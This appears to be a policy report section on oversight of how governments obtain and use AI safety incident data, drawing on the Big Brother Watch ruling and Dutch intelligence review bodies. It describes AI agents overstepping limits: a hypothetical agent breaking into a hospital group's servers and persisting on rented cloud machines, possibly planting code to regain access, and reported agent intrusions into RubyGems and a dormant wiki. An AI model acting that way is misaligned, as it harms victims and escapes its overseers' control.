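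Deletion dates limit how much an intruder or a curious official can find. Dutch services used to have to destroy data within 18 months unless they had established its relevance, but a 2024 law relaxed that duty, as NL Times' *Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD now able to investigate cyberattacks faster* explains. They may now keep a bulk dataset for another year at a time if they justify each extension, and CTIVD can overrule them. CTIVD thinks this suits operations better than a fixed period, but only if it keeps the power to intervene. An agency could apply the same rule to incident records, with a much shorter period for model weights. Deletion makes it harder to compare new incidents with old ones, and US agencies need the National Archives' approval to destroy federal records. The developer should keep the original in case of a later dispute.

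### What the European court required

After Edward Snowden's leaks, campaign groups and journalists sued the United Kingdom over practices including the bulk interception of communications, in which an intelligence agency collects a large volume of traffic and searches it afterwards. In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that states may do this, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". Officials must assess at each stage whether a step is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its aim and scope. The operation then needs supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards.

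Britain had a commissioner who supervised interception and a tribunal that heard complaints. The European Court of Human Rights praised both but found that they did not make up for three defects earlier in the process, according to its press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). A government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception. Warrant applications left out the categories of search terms. Agency staff could also use a search term linked to a particular person, such as an e-mail address, without prior internal approval.

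The British and Dutch governments had objected that explaining search terms in advance would seriously restrict interception, and the British tribunal had called it "entirely unrealistic". The court responded by dividing the work between an outside body, which sees the purpose of an operation and the categories of search term, and the agency, which approves the terms aimed at individuals. A similar division could work for safety data. An outsider would approve CAISI's plan to test a model's hacking ability, and a senior manager at the centre would approve any test on a particular hospital's software. The outsider need not be a judge, but must be independent of the executive. An official whom the president can dismiss at will would not be very independent.

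The ruling concerns private communications, so it doesn't govern safety data, and it does not bind the United States. The judges also did not require independent approval for everything. By 12 votes to five, they accepted Britain's arrangements for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies, because the law set clear, detailed rules and the system had adequate supervision and later review. Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, disagreed on that point alone. On the majority's reasoning, governments can rely more on review after the fact where detailed rules already exist, but most channels for safety data lack such rules.

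The case also shows how slow remedies after the fact can be. The first group applied to the court in September 2013 and won almost eight years later, after Parliament had replaced the law it had challenged.

### The Dutch move from approval to supervision

In the Netherlands, the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, can hack or tap someone only after the responsible minister gives permission and an independent committee, the TIB, finds that permission lawful. Two of the TIB's three members have wide experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive that would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements.

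In 2025 the TIB decided 4,615 requests, about 96 percent of them within a week, according to its annual report. It refused 206. The services revised almost 70 percent of those, often by narrowing them, and then got them approved, so about one request a week was refused for good. More than a quarter of the refusals of AIVD requests came from avoidable carelessness, such as missing information. Prior approval therefore stopped few operations but improved a good number of requests.

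The government thought this system was too slow for cyberattacks. A hacker may move to a new server before officials have finished the paperwork. *Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen*, an official explanation of earlier reform plans, adds that interception from cables has to start broadly and becomes targeted only as analysts filter the traffic. A committee can't meaningfully judge in advance whether the interception is targeted, so the government wanted officials to apply that test while the operation was running.

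A temporary law took effect on 1 July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. For some steps, it replaced the TIB's approval with binding supervision by CTIVD during and after the operation. For example, the services can add a target's new server to an operation in progress without a new request. CTIVD can end the use of a power or order the services to destroy data, and the minister can appeal these decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

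The supervisor was not ready because it had too little office space and the ten extra staff the government had promised in 2022 had not arrived. Bert Hubert, a former member of the TIB, wrote in June 2024 that the law would pass oversight "to people that don't exist" (berthub.eu's *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law*). CTIVD could supervise almost the whole law only from October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. Until then the services used several of the new powers little or not at all, partly because the TIB refused to assess requests that CTIVD could not supervise. Keeping the TIB in place as approver thus limited what could go wrong while CTIVD recruited staff.

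The law has shown limited results so far. In *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, their report to parliament, the responsible ministers, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), say that the powers the services did use made them faster. They base this on interviews inside the services and say they can't yet tell whether the law has met its aim. TIB (2025) saw no significant extra intelligence from the hacking operations under the new law. Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, reports that members of the D66 party asked what the ministers' optimism was based on, since they could not find it in either committee's findings.

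The law even slowed some decisions. A few approvals took more than four weeks. The TIB blames the new right of appeal, because it now has to set out every legal point in case a court reads the ruling. But the right of appeal proved useful in the only case so far, when the Council of State annulled a refusal because the TIB had relied on facts that turned out to be wrong.

CTIVD has never used its power to stop an operation under this law. It says milder interventions worked because the services knew it could stop them. That is plausible, but the services made only 70 requests under the law in 2025, or 1.5 percent of the total, so CTIVD has had little to stop.

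In August 2026 the cabinet published a draft that goes further, according to DutchNews' *Dutch spy agencies to get more powers against foreign enemies* (2026). Once ministers formally designated a foreign service as an adversary, the agencies could pursue, without prior permission, anyone they thought was working for it. A single watchdog would replace the two committees, check lawfulness afterwards and have the power to halt operations. Both committees favour a merger, but they acknowledge that the new body will need an internal structure that avoids the appearance of bias, since it could judge operations it had approved.

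Testing an unreleased model resembles the start of a cable interception, because nobody knows what will turn up. Supervision during the test therefore suits it better than detailed approval beforehand. Prior approval is better suited to sending the results to a prosecutor, because officials know by then what they have and who wants it. An agency that borrows the Dutch method should hire the supervisor's staff before it drops any approval. Binding powers also depend on the government's willingness to obey them. The University of Groningen's *Experts critical of Temporary Cyber Operations Act* describes a debate on the Dutch law at which supporters and critics agreed that oversight works only in a democracy and is vulnerable to a change of regime.

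### An agent loose on a Saturday morning

Officials can't wait a week for approval if a developer phones CAISI on a Saturday to report that one of its agents has broken into a hospital group's servers and is still running on computers the agent rented from a cloud company.

Some laws already require fast reporting, such as California's 24-hour deadline when life is at risk. The Super Intelligence Force warned on 10 October that it would not tolerate late notice, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning about a severe incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice (Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*).

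Reporting in stages would also help control safety data. In the first hours, responders need to know which systems the agent has reached, which internet addresses it uses and how to block it. They don't need the engineers' names or the company's analysis of its own mistakes, so the first report can leave those out.

The times in this table are suggestions.

| Time | Action | Who approves | What to record |
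|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 9:00 | The developer phones CAISSI | Nobody | Caller, time, and the purpose the developer gave |
| 9:20 | CAISSI sends a one-page warning to CISA and the NSA's security centre | CAISSI's duty officer, orally | Recipients, version sent, purpose, and when permission expires |
| 10:00 | CISA calls the hospital group and the cloud company | Covered by the duty officer's decision | Whom it called and what it told them |
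| 13:00 | The NSA's security centre asks for the transcript | CAISSI's director, after asking if an extract would do | Reason, and the number of each copy |
| Sunday, 9:00 | CAISSI sends the written file to the independent approver and notifies the developer | Nobody | Any transfer missing from the file, and why |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Permission expires unless confirmed | The independent approver | The decision, and proof of deletion if it is no |
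| Any later date | A prosecutor, a contracting office or a hacking unit asks for the report | The independent approver, in advance | The request and the answer |

The oral approvals cover only what officials need to do to stop the agent and warn its victims. Requests to use the data for prosecution, procurement or offensive hacking can wait until Tuesday. If the FBI has to seize a rented server to shut the agent down, it can get the server's address immediately, but it would need permission to use the report in a case against the developer. The NSA might ask for the transcript to find out whether the agent had planted code to regain access. According to National Law Review, the October guidance mentions this risk.

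The Dutch services have a similar emergency procedure. A minister gives permission orally, the service acts, and the written request must follow without delay. If the TIB then finds the permission unlawful, it can require the service to destroy everything collected. The share of requests made this way fell from 5.7 percent in 2023 to 2.9 percent in 2025, after the two committees jointly complained about late paperwork. The TIB found that the services had used the procedure wrongly four times in 2025, but imposed no consequences. A reviewer of safety data should publish its own share of emergency requests, because a rising share would suggest that staff were using emergencies to avoid the normal procedure. The Dutch rule treats a case as urgent if the service must act within seven days, which is too long for safety data if the approver can normally answer within a week.

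People would still remember on Tuesday, after the deletion, what they had read on Saturday. The emergency procedure allows that risk because the risk to the hospital's patients is greater.

### The case for fewer controls

Governments may need more information than they get, and each control makes it a little harder to obtain or use. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and said the takeover was not a security incident. When it published its first six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, the earliest case was almost a year old. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No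 Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into them, and the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

The public record contains several incidents that companies disclosed late and no proven case of an agency misusing safety data. This difference matters, but outsiders can detect a break-in much more easily than the misuse of a secret file.

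The testing bodies are also small. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, so the head of NIST was also its acting director (Associated Press). If five people handled its approvals, notices and deletions at $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $1.25 million, an eighth of the budget, and the centre would test fewer models. Congress could pay for the approver separately, but the Dutch experience suggests the money and the desks may come years late.

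Some companies would welcome these controls as a way to avoid accountability. A developer that could veto transfers might block one that exposed its negligence. If reporting an incident kept every related document out of court, a company might attach its most damaging e-mails to the report. To prevent these abuses, the independent approver should decide on transfers, and the developer should be able to comment but not refuse. A purpose limit should cover only the report itself, so that regulators can still use their own legal powers to obtain the same facts from the company. Deletion should stop as soon as anyone opens an investigation.

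Those objections apply more strongly to approval and separation than to the other controls. A purpose clause, an automatic e-mail and an expiry date cause almost no delay, and a small centre could adopt them this year. It could require prior approval only for transfers to enforcement, procurement and offensive units, because those transfers are rarely urgent and are hard to undo.

### Wider access and embedded evaluators

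Several proposals would give governments more information, which would change what oversight has to cover. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They propose letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies gather evidence and check the companies' claims. They also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent evaluation. More reports would mean more copies and more requests from federal agencies, on which the state's law places no conditions. California could require a federal agency to accept a written purpose limit before it receives a report.

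Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials have good reason to want these disclosures, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous models sooner than anyone outside the company expects. But they could also reveal research methods, which are worth more to a competitor than most incident records. Officials should read the most detailed disclosures on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. They should also stay out of decisions about contracts the developer's rivals are bidding on.

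Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. These evaluators would be private citizens, so no inspector general could examine their conduct as she could an agency employee's. If they briefed officials informally, the government would get safety data that no agreement covers. The contract between the company and the evaluators should therefore specify what the evaluators may tell the government and require them to report it in writing, with a copy to the company unless they suspect it is hiding a danger. The contract should also protect them from losing their access for making such a report.

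If the government embedded its own staff with a developer, the purpose limit would have to cover everything they saw and heard there, including informal conversations. After the placement, those staff would need a period away from enforcement and offensive work. The developer's building-entry and computer-access records would be the main evidence of what they had looked at.

Embedded evaluators could also reduce the amount of data that agencies hold. If CAISSI wanted to know whether a developer had fixed a bypass, an evaluator inside the company could rerun the test and send back the result without any transcripts. CAISSI would have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence, so it should occasionally send its own testers to repeat the work.
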